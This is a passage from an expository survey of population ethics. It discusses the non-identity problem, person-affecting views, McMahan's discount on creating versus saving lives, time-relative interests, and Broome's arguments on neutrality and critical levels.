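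Aaron's solution is to find something bad in Nina's life. On his Less Bad Theory, we have a reason to prevent what is bad but no reason to promote what is good, and one bad thing is unfulfilled potential. He measures potential by the lives human beings can have, not by the lives Nina could have had. Sixty happy years fall further short of human potential than 80 do, so the couple have a reason to prefer Leo.

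To defend this measure, Aaron describes a boy with a congenital disease who will die at 15 and never have more welfare than a contented dog. The boy does as well as he individually could, but most people think he suffers a misfortune that the dog doesn't. Aaron also wants to avoid saying that someone who lives happily to 150 suffers a terrible misfortune by not living for a million years. He suggests that the less likely human beings were to reach a level of welfare, the less it matters that someone misses out on it.

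The theory can also explain why we should help existing people. Giving Marta 20 more years reduces the gap between her life and the life she could have had. But nearly everyone's life falls short in some way, so the theory seems to give us a reason against creating nearly anyone.

Pummer presses this point with an example. You want a slice of watermelon, but opening your fridge will cause a woman to appear in a remote place, fully grown, and live for one pleasant day. She will feel no pain, have no frustrated desires and die peacefully while watching the sunset. Her life falls enormously short of human potential. If that is a serious reason not to create her, and one pleasant day isn't enough to outweigh it, you must leave the fridge closed, but Pummer thinks you may open it.

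### Pummer on future suffering

Pummer defends a narrow view but argues that it has fewer unwelcome implications than people suppose. Philosophers usually compare Nina and Leo by their overall welfare. Pummer thinks it matters whether one of them would have less welfare because they would suffer more or only because they would have less happiness.

He distinguishes two kinds of reason. A *requiring* reason to do something makes it wrong not to do it, unless other considerations defeat that reason. A *permitting* reason can make an act permissible without making it required. If you can stop a boulder from crushing a stranger only by losing your legs, the stranger's life is a requiring reason to help, and the loss of your legs is a permitting reason not to.

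Pummer argues that any suffering in a possible person's life gives us a requiring reason not to create that person, even if the life would be happy overall. Happiness gives us a permitting reason to create the person, but not a requiring one. So, as with McMahan's cancelling weight, ordinary parents do nothing wrong by having children. Teruji Thomas also distinguishes the two kinds of reason but bases them on a life's overall welfare.

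In each of the following cases, you can create Amy, Bobby or nobody:

| Amy's life | Bobby's life | May you create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | no |
| 40 happy years, no suffering | 60 happy years, no suffering | yes |
| 40 happy years, 6 months of suffering | 60 happy years, 6 months of suffering | no |

In the top row, Amy's suffering is a reason not to create her. Her happiness would make it permissible to create her if the only alternative were to create nobody. But Bobby would be just as happy, so her happiness can't justify creating her instead of him.

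Pummer's view departs from the usual intuition in the middle row. Amy has nothing at all to complain about, so on his view you may create her. Pummer suspects that most people who disagree aren't really imagining a life without suffering. They would have to imagine someone who is never bored, never disappointed and perfectly content to die at 40.

The bottom row requires an extra principle because Amy and Bobby would suffer equally, so the reasons against creating them at first seem to balance. Pummer argues that happiness can partly or completely *silence* the reason that suffering gives us not to create someone. Suppose that pressing a button would save Fred from breaking his toe and also create Amy, with 60 happy years and 6 months of suffering. You seem to be required to press it. But if the reason her suffering gives against creating her kept its full force, it would outweigh the reason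 to spare Fred a broken toe. Pummer concludes that Amy's happiness silences the reason against creating her.

When you choose between creating Amy and creating Bobby, his extra 20 years of happiness weaken the reason against creating him. The reason against creating Amy is not weakened in this way, because she would be less happy. You should therefore create Bobby.

This matters for large policies. If we invest in vaccines, the people alive in the future may live to 60, and if we don't, different people may live to 40. The longer lives will probably contain more suffering as well as more happiness. Suppose Amy would have 40 happy years and 6 months of suffering, and Bobby would have 60 happy years and 9 months of suffering. There is an overall reason to prefer Bobby's longer life only if his extra happiness silences more than 3 months of suffering.

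On Pummer's view, a small amount of suffering can determine whether it is wrong to create someone. In the middle row, you may create Amy. If we add the same pinprick to both lives and silencing works as he proposes, creating her becomes wrong. Yet the pinprick doesn't change how much better Bobby's life would be than Amy's. Pummer could say that creating Amy is only slightly wrong, but many people think the 20 missing years are a strong reason to create Bobby, and a reason based on Amy's pinprick can't be stronger than a pinprick justifies.

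### Thornley's dilemma: narrow views

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley tries to refute both narrow and wide person-affecting views. He targets any view on which, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create happy people, including views on which creating them makes the world better.

He starts with a choice between creating Amy at level 1 and creating Bobby at level 100. On narrow views, either is permissible. In Expanded Non-Identity, he adds the option of creating them both at level 10:

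| | Amy | Bobby | Total complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Amy | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| Only Bobby | never exists | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 90 |

A narrow view has to permit at least one of these options, and Thornley thinks that each possibility leads to trouble:

- If we may create only Amy, we may choose an option that is worse for her than creating both, even though creating both would add only another happy person and leave the two equally well off.
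- If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to add someone with a mediocre life. We could make Bobby's higher level as high as we like.
- If we may create only Bobby, adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create only Amy, although creating both is itself wrong.

Thornley compares the last possibility to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. The waiter then said there was also cherry, and Morgenbesser replied that in that case he would have the blueberry.

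As the last column of the table shows, minimising complaints leads to this third possibility. Its defenders can reasonably reply that, although cherry pie makes no difference to how good the apple pie is, the option of creating both does make a difference to Amy's complaint. Without that option she could only have been at level 1, but with it she could have been at 10. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends the general idea that whether one outcome is worse than another may depend on a third. It is still odd that Amy's complaint is about our failure to do something that would have been wrong.

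An online commenter raised a different objection: Amy and Bobby are only hypothetical, so we shouldn't talk as if we could identify each of them in advance. Without their identities, the choice is just between numbers of people at various levels. But we can instead describe the options by their physical causes. Combining one egg and sperm will lead to a person at level 1, combining another pair will lead to a person at level 100, and combining both pairs will lead to two people at level 10. Described this way, the three possibilities are just as troubling.

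### Thornley's dilemma: wide views

Wide views avoid this problem because they forbid creating only Amy even before the third option is added. Thornley tests them with a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity, in which we first decide whether to create Amy at level 1 and then decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Taken separately, each choice is between creating a happy person and creating nobody, so either option seems permissible. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we get the result that wide views forbid when we must create one or the other.

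Thornley imagines that two levers control who exists. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. He then argues as follows:

1. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither. Pulling both creates Amy instead of Bobby, so on a wide view it is wrong.
2. If it makes no moral difference whether the levers are tied together, it is also wrong to pull both when they are separate. So once we have pulled the left lever, we mustn't pull the right one.
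3. If it makes no moral difference what we did in the past, we mustn't pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
4. But pulling the right lever just means not creating Bobby. So we are required to create Bobby, which no person-affecting view can accept.

A defender of a wide view must therefore say that either the tying of the levers or our past choices can matter. Letting past choices matter is awkward because they may be decades old. Suppose a friend asks you whether to have a child who would have a wonderful life. On a view that counts past choices, you would have to say no if your friend had once declined to have an even happier child.

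Several people have tried to defend a dependence on one factor or the other. Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers together matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Perhaps we may create only Amy when those options are available. Thornley doubts that this will appeal to defenders of wide views. He imagines four buttons, which create only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. It is hard to see why someone who thinks we must choose Bobby when we have to create one or the other would let us press Amy's button just because we could also have created both or neither.

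Lukas Gloor objects to creating only Amy because it shows a lack of concern for the people we might create. If Amy and Bobby didn't know which of them would be at level 1 and which at level 100, they might agree to have both created, or neither, or only the happier one. They would never agree to create only the one at level 1. Choosing that result is careless if we could easily have avoided it, but excusable if we had a good reason or didn't foresee the later choice. Thornley objects to views of this kind because he doubts that our intentions affect what we are permitted to do, though they may affect how much we are to blame.

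Michael St Jules argues that the passing of time makes a difference. When we first choose, both Amy and Bobby are possible people. Once we have created Amy, only Bobby's existence depends on what we do next. On his view, if we made a mistake, it was to create Amy without committing ourselves to creating Bobby later, and we are now free not to create him. Thornley asks why we should have made that commitment, since it wouldn't have been better for Amy. If it would have been better for Bobby, that gives us some reason to say that we should create him even when Amy isn't involved.

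A defender of a wide view could answer that the commitment is better for neither Amy nor Bobby, but that we should compare the lives of everyone whose existence is still undecided when we choose. Tying the levers together then matters because it turns two choices into one, so we have to compare Amy's life with Bobby's. This position is consistent, but it allows us to reach a forbidden result through two permissible choices, even if we planned both from the start.

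## Saving an existing person or creating a new one

If a couple could have either Leo, who would live to 80, or Nina, who would live to 60, most people would think Leo's extra 20 years are a reason to have him. They would also think it is a reason to operate on Marta, who already exists, if the operation would give her 20 more years. Having Leo rather than Nina and operating on Marta would each add 20 years of good life to the world. McMahan asks whether both additions matter equally, and finds that three judgements most of us would make about this can't all be true.

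### Three ways to add 20 years

Besides Marta, Leo and Nina, the argument needs a future person. Felix will be born whatever anyone does, and he will die at 60 unless someone helps him. You can do only one of three things:

| | Leo | Nina | Felix | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: create Leo in place of Nina | 80 | never exists | 60 | 60 |
| B: extend Felix's life | never exists | 60 | 80 | 60 |
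| C: extend Marta's life | never exists | 60 | 60 | 80 |

All four would be equally happy in every year of their lives, and the effects on everyone else balance out. Whichever act you choose, three people live, one to 80 and two to 60.

Two people will be born after you choose between acts A and B. If you do neither, both will die at 60. Either act ensures that one of them lives to 80, so A and B seem equally good.

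B and C also seem equally good. Felix and Marta would each gain 20 years, and the only difference is that Marta is alive when you choose. You know nothing else about her, so she might be 60 and close to death, or a baby who will benefit from your help decades from now.

But C seems better than A. If you choose A, Marta dies 20 years early so that one child can be born instead of another. McMahan suspects that many people would think this wrong, and his own first reaction is the same. He thinks many would say so even if C gave Marta only 10 more years.

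If A is exactly as good as B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A is exactly as good as C. So at least one of the three judgements is mistaken. The judgements still conflict if A and B are only roughly equal, as two careers might be, because if B is exactly as good as C, and C is better than A, then B is better than A.

### The Medical Programmes

Parfit devised a case that supports the first judgement. Some pregnant women have a condition, J, which will give their child a disability unless they have a simple treatment. Other women have a condition, K, which will give the same disability to any child they conceive while they have it. K is incurable but always disappears within two months. A health service has planned two programmes and can afford only one:

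- Pregnancy testing would find women with J and treat them. Each year, 1,000 children would escape the disability.
- Preconception testing would find women with K and advise them to wait two months. Each year, 1,000 women would have a child without the disability instead of a different child with it.

Neither programme can start for a year, so none of the children they would affect has been conceived yet. The disability is not trivial, but a life with it is clearly worth living.

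If the health service cancels pregnancy testing, 1,000 children a year are worse off, because the treatment would have spared them the disability. No child is worse off if it cancels preconception testing instead, because the children born with the disability would otherwise never have existed. Parfit still judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. On what he calls the No-Difference View, it makes no moral difference whether an outcome with less welfare is worse for anyone in particular.

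Parfit reaches this judgement by comparing the two groups of children who might have the disability. The groups would be the same size and equally badly off. Only the first group could have escaped the disability, but this doesn't make them worse off than the second. (Parfit assumes that they never find out, since knowing might make the disability harder to bear.) Nor does it give them a stronger claim to help, so if the health service runs pregnancy testing, the children it treats are just luckier.

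This reasoning assumes that we should compare the groups with each other. Someone who rejects the No-Difference View will instead compare each child's life with the life that child could have had. On that comparison, only the first group has lost something. So the reasoning mostly spells out the view and gives an opponent little reason to accept it.

The case itself may be more persuasive. McMahan adds that if pregnancy testing would prevent the disability in 999 children and preconception testing would prevent it in 1,000 births, canceling pregnancy testing seems better, even though this would be worse for 999 people.

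*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* about a real version of the choice. Catching the Zika virus during pregnancy can cause severe brain abnormalities in the child. A government could pay for mosquito repellent, which would protect children who were going to be conceived anyway, or for contraception, which would let women delay pregnancy and have different children at a safer time. Of the readers surveyed, 52 per cent preferred repellent and 37 per cent preferred contraception.

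The reasons people gave undermine this apparent evidence against the No-Difference View. After the researchers explained the non-identity problem, 135 participants mentioned it when explaining their choice, and 116 of them said it had made no difference. The most common reason for preferring repellent was that contraception would limit women's reproductive freedom. Some people also thought one method would work better, although they were supposed to treat the two as equally effective. So few people seem to care much about non-identity when they choose between health programmes, but we can't infer from the survey what they would say if nothing else were at stake.

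Philosophers are more divided. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) wrote that he had once assumed most people would accept the No-Difference View, but that this was "not yet true". He wrote that many of those who had thought about the problem held what he called a Two-Tier View. On this view, we have reasons to avoid bad effects that are worse for nobody, but these reasons are weaker than they would be if the effects were worse for particular people.

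### Distance in time and space

The second judgement, that helping Felix is as good as helping Marta, depends on whether it matters when a person lives. Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. If I shoot an arrow into a distant wood and wound someone, I can't excuse myself by saying that the person was far away, or that I didn't know who it was. Parfit thinks the same is true if the person is far away in time.

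McMahan rejects the possible reply that we may favour Marta because she is our contemporary, as we may favour friends and relatives. He thinks this stretches the idea of a special relationship until it means nothing. We may never have met Marta, and Felix might be born next year, which would make him our contemporary too.

Still, the difference affects our reactions. When McMahan asked Parfit about the Medical Programmes in March 2012, Parfit confirmed that he had realised the example would be more convincing if pregnancy testing helped future children rather than existing ones. Replacing Felix with Marta makes people less willing to accept the No-Difference View, although hardly anyone would argue that Marta matters more because she is already alive.

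### A discount on noncomparative benefits

McMahan therefore keeps the second judgement and gives up the first. He discounts noncomparative benefits, which are benefits whose absence is worse for nobody. This discount applies to Leo's advantage over Nina but not to the 20 years that Felix or Marta would gain. On this view, B and C are equally good, and both are better than A.

McMahan doesn't apply the discount to comparative benefits, such as the longer of two lives that Leo himself could have, and he suggests no similar discount on harms.

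To support the discount, McMahan considers what the people affected could truthfully think. If you do A, Felix dies at 60. He can point out that B would have given him another 20 years without being worse for anyone. McMahan calls this "a bitter thought". If you do B, Felix gets his 20 years, Nina can be glad of her 60, and Leo never exists, so nobody is entitled to a bitter thought.

This test is flawed because it counts only people who exist. If you do B, Leo never exists, so he can't regret missing the 80 happy years he could have been grateful for. Parfit makes a related point about the claim that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody. He thinks it may be more important to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude, but that this could only be a difference of degree. On this view, Leo's benefit could count for less, but it could not be ignored.

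The discount also faces an objection when applied to large policies. Parfit imagines a community that chooses cheap energy, causing global warming that greatly lowers the quality of life several centuries later. By then, everyone alive owes their existence to the policy, so the better lives that other people could have had would have been noncomparative benefits. If those benefits count for less, we have less reason to choose the expensive energy than we would if the same people were going to live either way, but Parfit thinks our reason is equally strong in both cases.

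A defender of the discount can reply that these people suffer some harms, not just smaller benefits. The pain of people injured in floods and heatwaves would count in full, or nearly so. But much of the difference between the two futures might consist of good things that nobody gets to enjoy, and the discount would apply to those.

### How heavy the discount must be

We can calculate how heavy a discount would be needed to protect living people. Let *d* be the weight of a year in a new life when the alternative is that nobody is created, and let a year added to a living person's life have a weight of 1. A new life of *L* years then outweighs *S* more years for a living person if

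*d* × *L* > *S*.

| Extra years for the living person | Length of the new life | The new life wins if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 80 | 1/40 |
| one day | 80 | about 1/29,000 |

The top row is McMahan's example, in which we can either save a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, or create someone who would live to 60. McMahan assumes that everyone would save the 20-year-old. Any discount on the new person's welfare gives this result. Without a discount, the two options are equal.

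McMahan's other example, in the third row, compares creating a person who would live for 80 years with giving a living person only two more years. Creating the new person is better unless a year in the new life counts for less than a fortieth as much as a year in the living person's. McMahan doesn't say where the limit is, but he points out that even most views with a discount imply this, which many people would find hard to accept.

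We could make the discount heavier still, but another of McMahan's examples suggests it should be fairly light. Suppose Nina would live only to 40, and you can give Felix only five more years, from 60 to 65. Creating Leo in Nina's place adds 40 years. If a noncomparative year counts for less than an eighth of a comparative one, you should help Felix instead, which McMahan finds hard to accept. So it seems the weight must be above 1/8 in this case, but below 1/40 if Marta is to have her two years.

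One way to satisfy both requirements is to discount twice, which McMahan mentions as a possibility. The first discount applies to all noncomparative benefits. The second applies only when the alternative is to create nobody. Suppose the first reduces a year to a fifth of its value, and the second reduces it again to a tenth of that:

- Creating Leo in place of a Nina who would live to 40 counts for 40 × 1/5 = 8 years, which is more than Felix's 5.
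- Creating Leo when nobody would otherwise exist counts for 80 × 1/50 = 1.6 years, which is less than Marta's 2.

But in the original choice, where Nina would live to 60, Leo's extra 20 years count for 20 × 1/5 = 4, while his whole life counts for only 1.6. The double discount therefore has the same puzzling implication as McMahan's weaker asymmetry, that a smaller benefit matters more than a larger one.

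Even with the double discount, two new lives like Leo's would count for 3.2 years and outweigh Marta's two. McMahan adds that a general reason to create people whose lives are worth living seems to lead to the repugnant conclusion. He ends by saying that he never had any real hope of solving these problems. He thinks every complete and coherent moral theory may have some implication we can't tolerate, and he regards this possibility as a greater threat to moral realism (the view that there are moral truths) than the usual philosophical arguments against it.

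### Parfit's replies

In the same conversation in 2012, Parfit told McMahan that he did not think it was as good to create someone who would live for 60 years as to give a living person 60 more. He expected this to follow from Theory X, the theory he was looking for to solve the non-identity problem whether or not the number of people was fixed. But he denied that saving the living person is better *because* failing to do so would be worse for someone. Since neither he nor anyone else had found Theory X, his reply left open why saving the living person is better.

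Parfit also suggested that even a theory that ignores who gains can imply that saving people is better than creating them, because creating someone spreads the same total among more people. Suppose ten people on an island would each live for 60 years. If we give one of them 60 more years, the average rises to 66. If we instead create an eleventh person who lives for 60 years, the total is the same but the average stays at 60.

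McMahan agrees that this is a point in favour of saving, but he thinks it matters little in a world with as many people as ours. If 8 billion people would each live for 60 years, giving one of them 60 more would raise the average lifespan by about a quarter of a second. The suggestion also makes the case for saving Marta depend on how many other people there are, which seems to have little to do with why we should save her.

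In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis argues for the opposite of McMahan's discount. He claims that when the universe's total lifespan is limited, extra years add more value as new lives than as additions to lives that are already good. He adds that if people who never exist are worse off for it, they should have priority over those who would merely live longer. This second claim challenges comparativists in particular. If never existing leaves Leo at zero and Marta already has 60 good years, concern for the worse off seems to favour creating Leo over extending Marta's life.

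### Dying and never being conceived

Lewis's second claim treats never existing as a loss like any other. Pummer examines this idea by comparing two cases in which 80 years of good life are never lived. In the first, Jane steps in front of a bus and dies instantly. In the second, Lucy never exists because a particular couple didn't have sex at 11:39 p.m. on 19 June 2016.

Pummer points out that public health officials need to know whether to treat these cases alike. The Global Burden of Disease study, which many officials use to set priorities, counts the years people lose by dying early. If Lucy's missing years matter as much as Jane's, the study should arguably count years like Lucy's too, and fertility clinics could then compete with cancer wards for funding.

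Most of us think that Jane suffers a terrible misfortune and Lucy doesn't. Pummer again objects that a death and a failure to exist can be almost identical, when something perishes just after or just before it becomes a person.

Someone might reply that there is no sharp threshold, and that the loss increases gradually as the thing comes closer to being a person. Pummer answers that there would then be some loss even when the thing falls slightly short of being a person, which people who think Lucy can't lose anything want to deny.

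The better reply is that someone who dies after existing for a second loses very little, while Jane loses a great deal. But this reply needs an explanation of why losing the same future would be much worse for one person than for another.

### Time-relative interests

McMahan has developed an account of this kind. The simplest view is that death is bad because it deprives us of good life, so the more good life we lose, the worse death is. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan calls this the Life Comparative Account. It implies that the worst time to die is just after we begin to exist, when we have the most to lose. Yet many people who believe that we begin to exist at conception don't think that failing to implant in the womb is a great misfortune for an embryo.

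McMahan prefers the Time-Relative Interest Account. On this account, the strength of your present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit is and how closely you are now connected to your future self who would receive it. These connections include memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits, and they must be grounded in the same functioning brain.

The account builds on an argument by Parfit. Suppose surgeons could move the two halves of your brain into two different bodies, and each half could support a conscious mind with your memories and character. The two resulting people couldn't both be you, since they would be different people. But each of them would preserve most of what you care about in surviving. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the psychological relations that normally come with identity, not identity itself. Unlike identity, these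 relations can be stronger or weaker.

We can illustrate the account with invented numbers. Let a connection of 1 be as strong as possible:

| | Years of good life at stake | Connection to later life | Strength of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus that has just become conscious | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Newborn baby | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |

The 20-year-old has the strongest interest in continuing to live, despite having the fewest years to lose. The fetus would lose the most years but is barely connected to the person who would enjoy them. McMahan thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, and that dying immediately afterwards is "no different in substance" from never existing.

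This resolves a difficulty for his discount. Suppose you can either create someone who will live for 80 years or save a different individual who has just begun to exist and will also live for 80 years. Under the discount, the second benefit should matter much more because it is comparative, but few people treat it that way. McMahan notes that about two-thirds of naturally conceived embryos die in the first months of pregnancy, and that no scientifically advanced society has spent more than a trivial amount trying to save them.

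The example shows that comparative benefits of the same size don't always have the same weight, not that creating people matters nearly as much as saving them. Saving an individual who has only just begun to exist may matter hardly more than creating one, but saving a 20-year-old matters far more than either.

This leaves a problem for anyone who thinks that abortion is often permissible. McMahan argues as follows:

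1. Saving a fetus's life is at least as important as conferring an equal benefit by creating someone.
2. If abortion is often permissible, other considerations must often outweigh the benefit to the fetus of going on living.
3. So that benefit has relatively little weight.
4. So the equal benefit of being created has relatively little weight too, and probably less.

But he also thinks that if Nina would live only to 40, creating Leo instead of her is better than giving Felix five more years. This suggests that noncomparative benefits have considerable weight. He doesn't know how to reconcile the two views.

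The third step is open to question. A woman's right to decide what happens inside her body may outweigh the benefit of being created even if that benefit is important. Nobody has to give up a kidney to save a stranger, but we don't conclude from this that the stranger's life matters little. A defender of abortion who appeals to a woman's right over her body therefore needn't conclude that the benefit of being created is small.

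Injuries before birth raise a further problem. If killing a fetus is like preventing a person from existing, then injuring one seems to be like creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. McMahan compares injuring an embryo with choosing to implant an already injured embryo instead of its uninjured identical twin. Inflicting the injury seems much worse to most of us, even though the embryos in both cases have no significant interest in their futures at the time.

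One explanation of why injuring a fetus seems worse than aborting it is that the injury will frustrate interests the child develops later, whereas abortion prevents those interests from arising. McMahan has come to think that this explanation often fails. An injury that shapes someone's life from birth affects whom she marries, what work she does and which children she has. As an adult, she may care more about these people and projects than about anything in the healthier life she could have had. Her actual interests might then be better satisfied with the injury than without it, though causing it still seems clearly wrong.

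### Whether people are replaceable

So far the choice has been between helping a living person and creating someone else. The total view faces a harder test when creating someone else makes up for killing a person. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer said the view treats sentient beings like "receptacles of something valuable", so that breaking one wouldn't matter if we could pour its contents into another without spilling any.

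If a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and breeds another that is equally happy, total welfare stays the same. Singer was willing to accept that animals with no sense of their own future might be replaceable in this way. He denied that people are replaceable, because killing them thwarts their preferences about their own futures.

But a replacement would have preferences too, and if satisfying them counts in favour of creating that person, it could make up for thwarting the existing person's preferences. Singer compared life to a journey in "Life's Uncertain Voyage" (1987), which Elstein discusses in *The Asymmetry of Creating and Not Creating Life* (2005). A traveller who has to turn back halfway has wasted all the preparation, whereas someone who never sets out has wasted nothing. Like time-relative interests, the comparison explains why death is worse for an adult with plans than for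 an infant, and why neither death is quite like never existing.

Utilitarians can build a similar idea into their theory of value. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell considers someone who dies in the prime of life and is replaced by a slightly happier person. He suggests that death is bad in itself to the extent that it cuts short important plans and projects, as well as preventing future happiness. If this badness outweighs the gain in happiness, the replacement makes things worse.

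Chappell later decided that this couldn't be the whole explanation. In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (2022), Chappell points out that a happy teenager who dies painlessly has still had a life worth living, even though death thwarted all her plans. So thwarting someone's plans must be less bad than even a fairly short happy life is good, and creating a much happier person instead could outweigh it.

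*The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an online essay, interprets the complaint about receptacles differently, as the worry that utilitarians treat people as "replaceable without regret". In Chappell's example, a utilitarian has enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent about which to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks she is making a serious mistake and should feel torn, because each person matters separately and whichever she saves, she loses something that nothing can replace. A utilitarian can accept this by valuing each person's welfare for its own sake, not just as a contribution to a total.

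This answers the charge that utilitarians can't regret a death, but it doesn't change what they should do. Someone who feels torn may still conclude that the happier substitute is better. To avoid that conclusion, Chappell again appeals to partiality towards people who exist independently of our choice. This partiality gives us a reason to save Marta in addition to the impersonal reason to want more good lives, which is our only reason to create Leo.

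Vasco Grilo, in an online reply to Chappell, doubts that there is any further reason. He compares a world where 100 people live for 100 years with one where 100 people live for 50 years and 100 new people then replace them for another 50. Every year is equally good, and he considers the worlds equally valuable. Chappell asks him to imagine that it is year 49 and he can either save everyone or let them die and be replaced. Grilo suspects that we prefer to save them because we can't help picturing a frightening last year, which the example rules out.

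Another commenter, Ariel Simnegar, thinks the impersonal reason accounts for nearly all the value of saving a life. Suppose you can either use an instant artificial womb to give one woman the baby she wants or save another woman's newborn from a painless death. The women would be equally happy with a child and equally sad without one. Simnegar sees little difference in value between the two options, and thinks many people would rather create two babies than save one.

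But time-relative interests give us a reason to distrust this comparison. A newborn has only a weak connection to its future, so saving it may be only slightly more important than creating a baby. We can infer little from that about how important it is to save an adult.

Chappell tentatively gives the benefit of being created about half the weight of an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway, but says he could easily be persuaded of any weight from 0.2 to 0.8. The hospital's two options are equal at a weight of 0.25, which falls within this range, so the range doesn't settle the choice between Marta and Leo.

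## Whether adding a happy person can be morally neutral

Chappell gives Leo's welfare less weight than Marta's. Many people would give it no weight. They think Leo's birth would make the world neither better nor worse, except through its effects on other people. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He finds it very attractive but concludes it is false.

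Whether adding a happy person can be morally neutral matters for much more than family planning. When safer roads save people's lives, many of those people go on to have children, who have children of their own. Broome expects these descendants to have far more welfare in total than the people saved, yet economists who estimate the value of road safety leave them out. Overcrowding can't justify leaving them out, because everyone who stays alive also uses up resources, and we don't treat that as a reason to let people die.

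The intuition is about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone must do, and it applies only to some levels of welfare. Broome accepts that adding a life full of suffering makes the world worse, as the procreation asymmetry implies, and allows that adding an extremely good life may make it better. The neutral range is his term for the welfare levels in between, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

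### Why "neutral" can't mean "equally good"

In his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), Broome shows that if having a child makes the world neither better nor worse, this can't be because the world is exactly as good either way. Suppose a couple can have no child, have Leo at a welfare level of 1, or have Leo at a level of 2, and their choice affects nobody else.

| | Everyone else | Leo |
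|---|---|---|
| No child | the same | never exists |
| Leo has the worse life | the same | 1 |
| Leo has the better life | the same | 2 |

If having Leo at welfare level 1 and having him at level 2 are each exactly as good as having no child, they are exactly as good as each other. But level 2 is better for Leo and no worse for anyone else, so it is better overall. Therefore, at most one welfare level can be neutral in this sense.

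Larry Temkin denies that comparisons between outcomes must fit together in this way. He suggests that different considerations may matter when we compare different pairs of outcomes. Perhaps only other people's welfare matters when we compare having Leo with having no child, but Leo's welfare also matters when we compare his two possible lives.

Broome replies that being better means having more goodness, as being taller means having more height, so "better than" can't go round in a circle. "To the left of" can, when people sit at a round table, but only because there is no such property as leftness for them to have more or less of. He also has a case in which the same consideration applies throughout:

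| | Leo | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | never exists |
| B | 2 | never exists | never exists |
| C | 3 | never exists | 1 |

Suppose we judge each pair of outcomes only by the welfare of people who exist in both. Then only Leo's welfare counts when we compare A with B and B with C, so B is better than A, and C is better than B. It follows that C is better than A. But A and C each contain one person at 3 and one at 1, so they must be equally good unless it matters who has which life.

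### Greedy neutrality

A more promising idea is that having Leo and having no child are incomparable, like Marta's possible careers in music and medicine. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal. Broome gives the example of a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. If having Leo and having no child are incomparable in this way, Leo's life at level 2 can be better than his life at level 1, even though neither is better or worse than having no child.

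This deals with the couple's choice, but a new problem arises when Leo's birth affects someone else. Suppose that 30 and 60 are both in the neutral range:

| | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

B isn't worse than A, because it only adds Leo at a neutral level. C is better than B, because it contains more welfare and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A, because then B, which is worse than C, would be worse than A too. Yet Marta loses 20 years in the move from A to C, and the only other change is the addition of Leo, whose existence is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral one should add up to a bad change. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it can "swallow up" losses to existing people. It can swallow up gains too.

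Broome thinks greediness makes the intuition useless in practice. He expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people, and also to change how many people are ever born, partly by forcing huge numbers of people to migrate. If the change in population is neutral, we would like to ignore it and say that global warming is bad because of the deaths. But if the change is also greedy, it may cancel the badness of the deaths, and global warming may not be bad after all. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range.

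### Critical levels and critical ranges

Broome is left with at most one neutral level, which other writers call the critical level. If its value is *q*, a person whose welfare is *w* adds *w* − *q* to the value of the world. The value of a population of *n* people is then

*V* = (*w*₁ − *q*) + (*w*₂ − *q*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *q*).

The total view sets the critical level, *q*, at zero, the level of a neutral life. But Bossert, Cato and Kamaga emphasise in *The structure of critical sets* that *q* needn't be set there. If *q* is above that level, adding a life that is good for the person who lives it but falls below *q* makes the world worse.

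A critical-range view keeps the neutral range by using many values of *q* at once. Under Thornley's definition in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great for every *q* in the range. If one population has greater value for some values of *q* and the other has greater value for others, the two are incomparable.

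We can use these formulas to work out how much an existing person may lose for the sake of a new life. If creating someone at level *w* lowers existing people's total welfare by *c*, the result is better when *w* − *q* > *c*. In the hospital's choice, Leo's welfare would be 80 and Marta would lose 20, so funding the fertility treatment is better if *q* is below 60.

| Critical level | Operate on Marta | Fund fertility treatment | Better option |
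|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 140 | treatment |
| 50 | 30 | 40 | treatment |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | equal |
| 65 | 15 | 10 | operation |

A critical level can therefore favour Marta only if it is very high. At a level of 65, a new person with 60 happy years makes the world worse, and so does Marta's own life if it ends at 60. A critical range from 0 to 65 makes the two options incomparable, because its lower values favour the treatment and its highest values favour the operation.

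Thornley shows that greediness can be extreme even when the neutral range is narrow. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and only one person exists, at level 20. Lowering her welfare to 19 and adding someone at level 2 doesn't make the outcome worse. Neither does lowering it to 18 and adding two people at level 2. We can continue until she is at −10 and there are 30 people at level 2, and the outcome is still no worse than if she existed alone at 20.

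### Rabinowicz's defence

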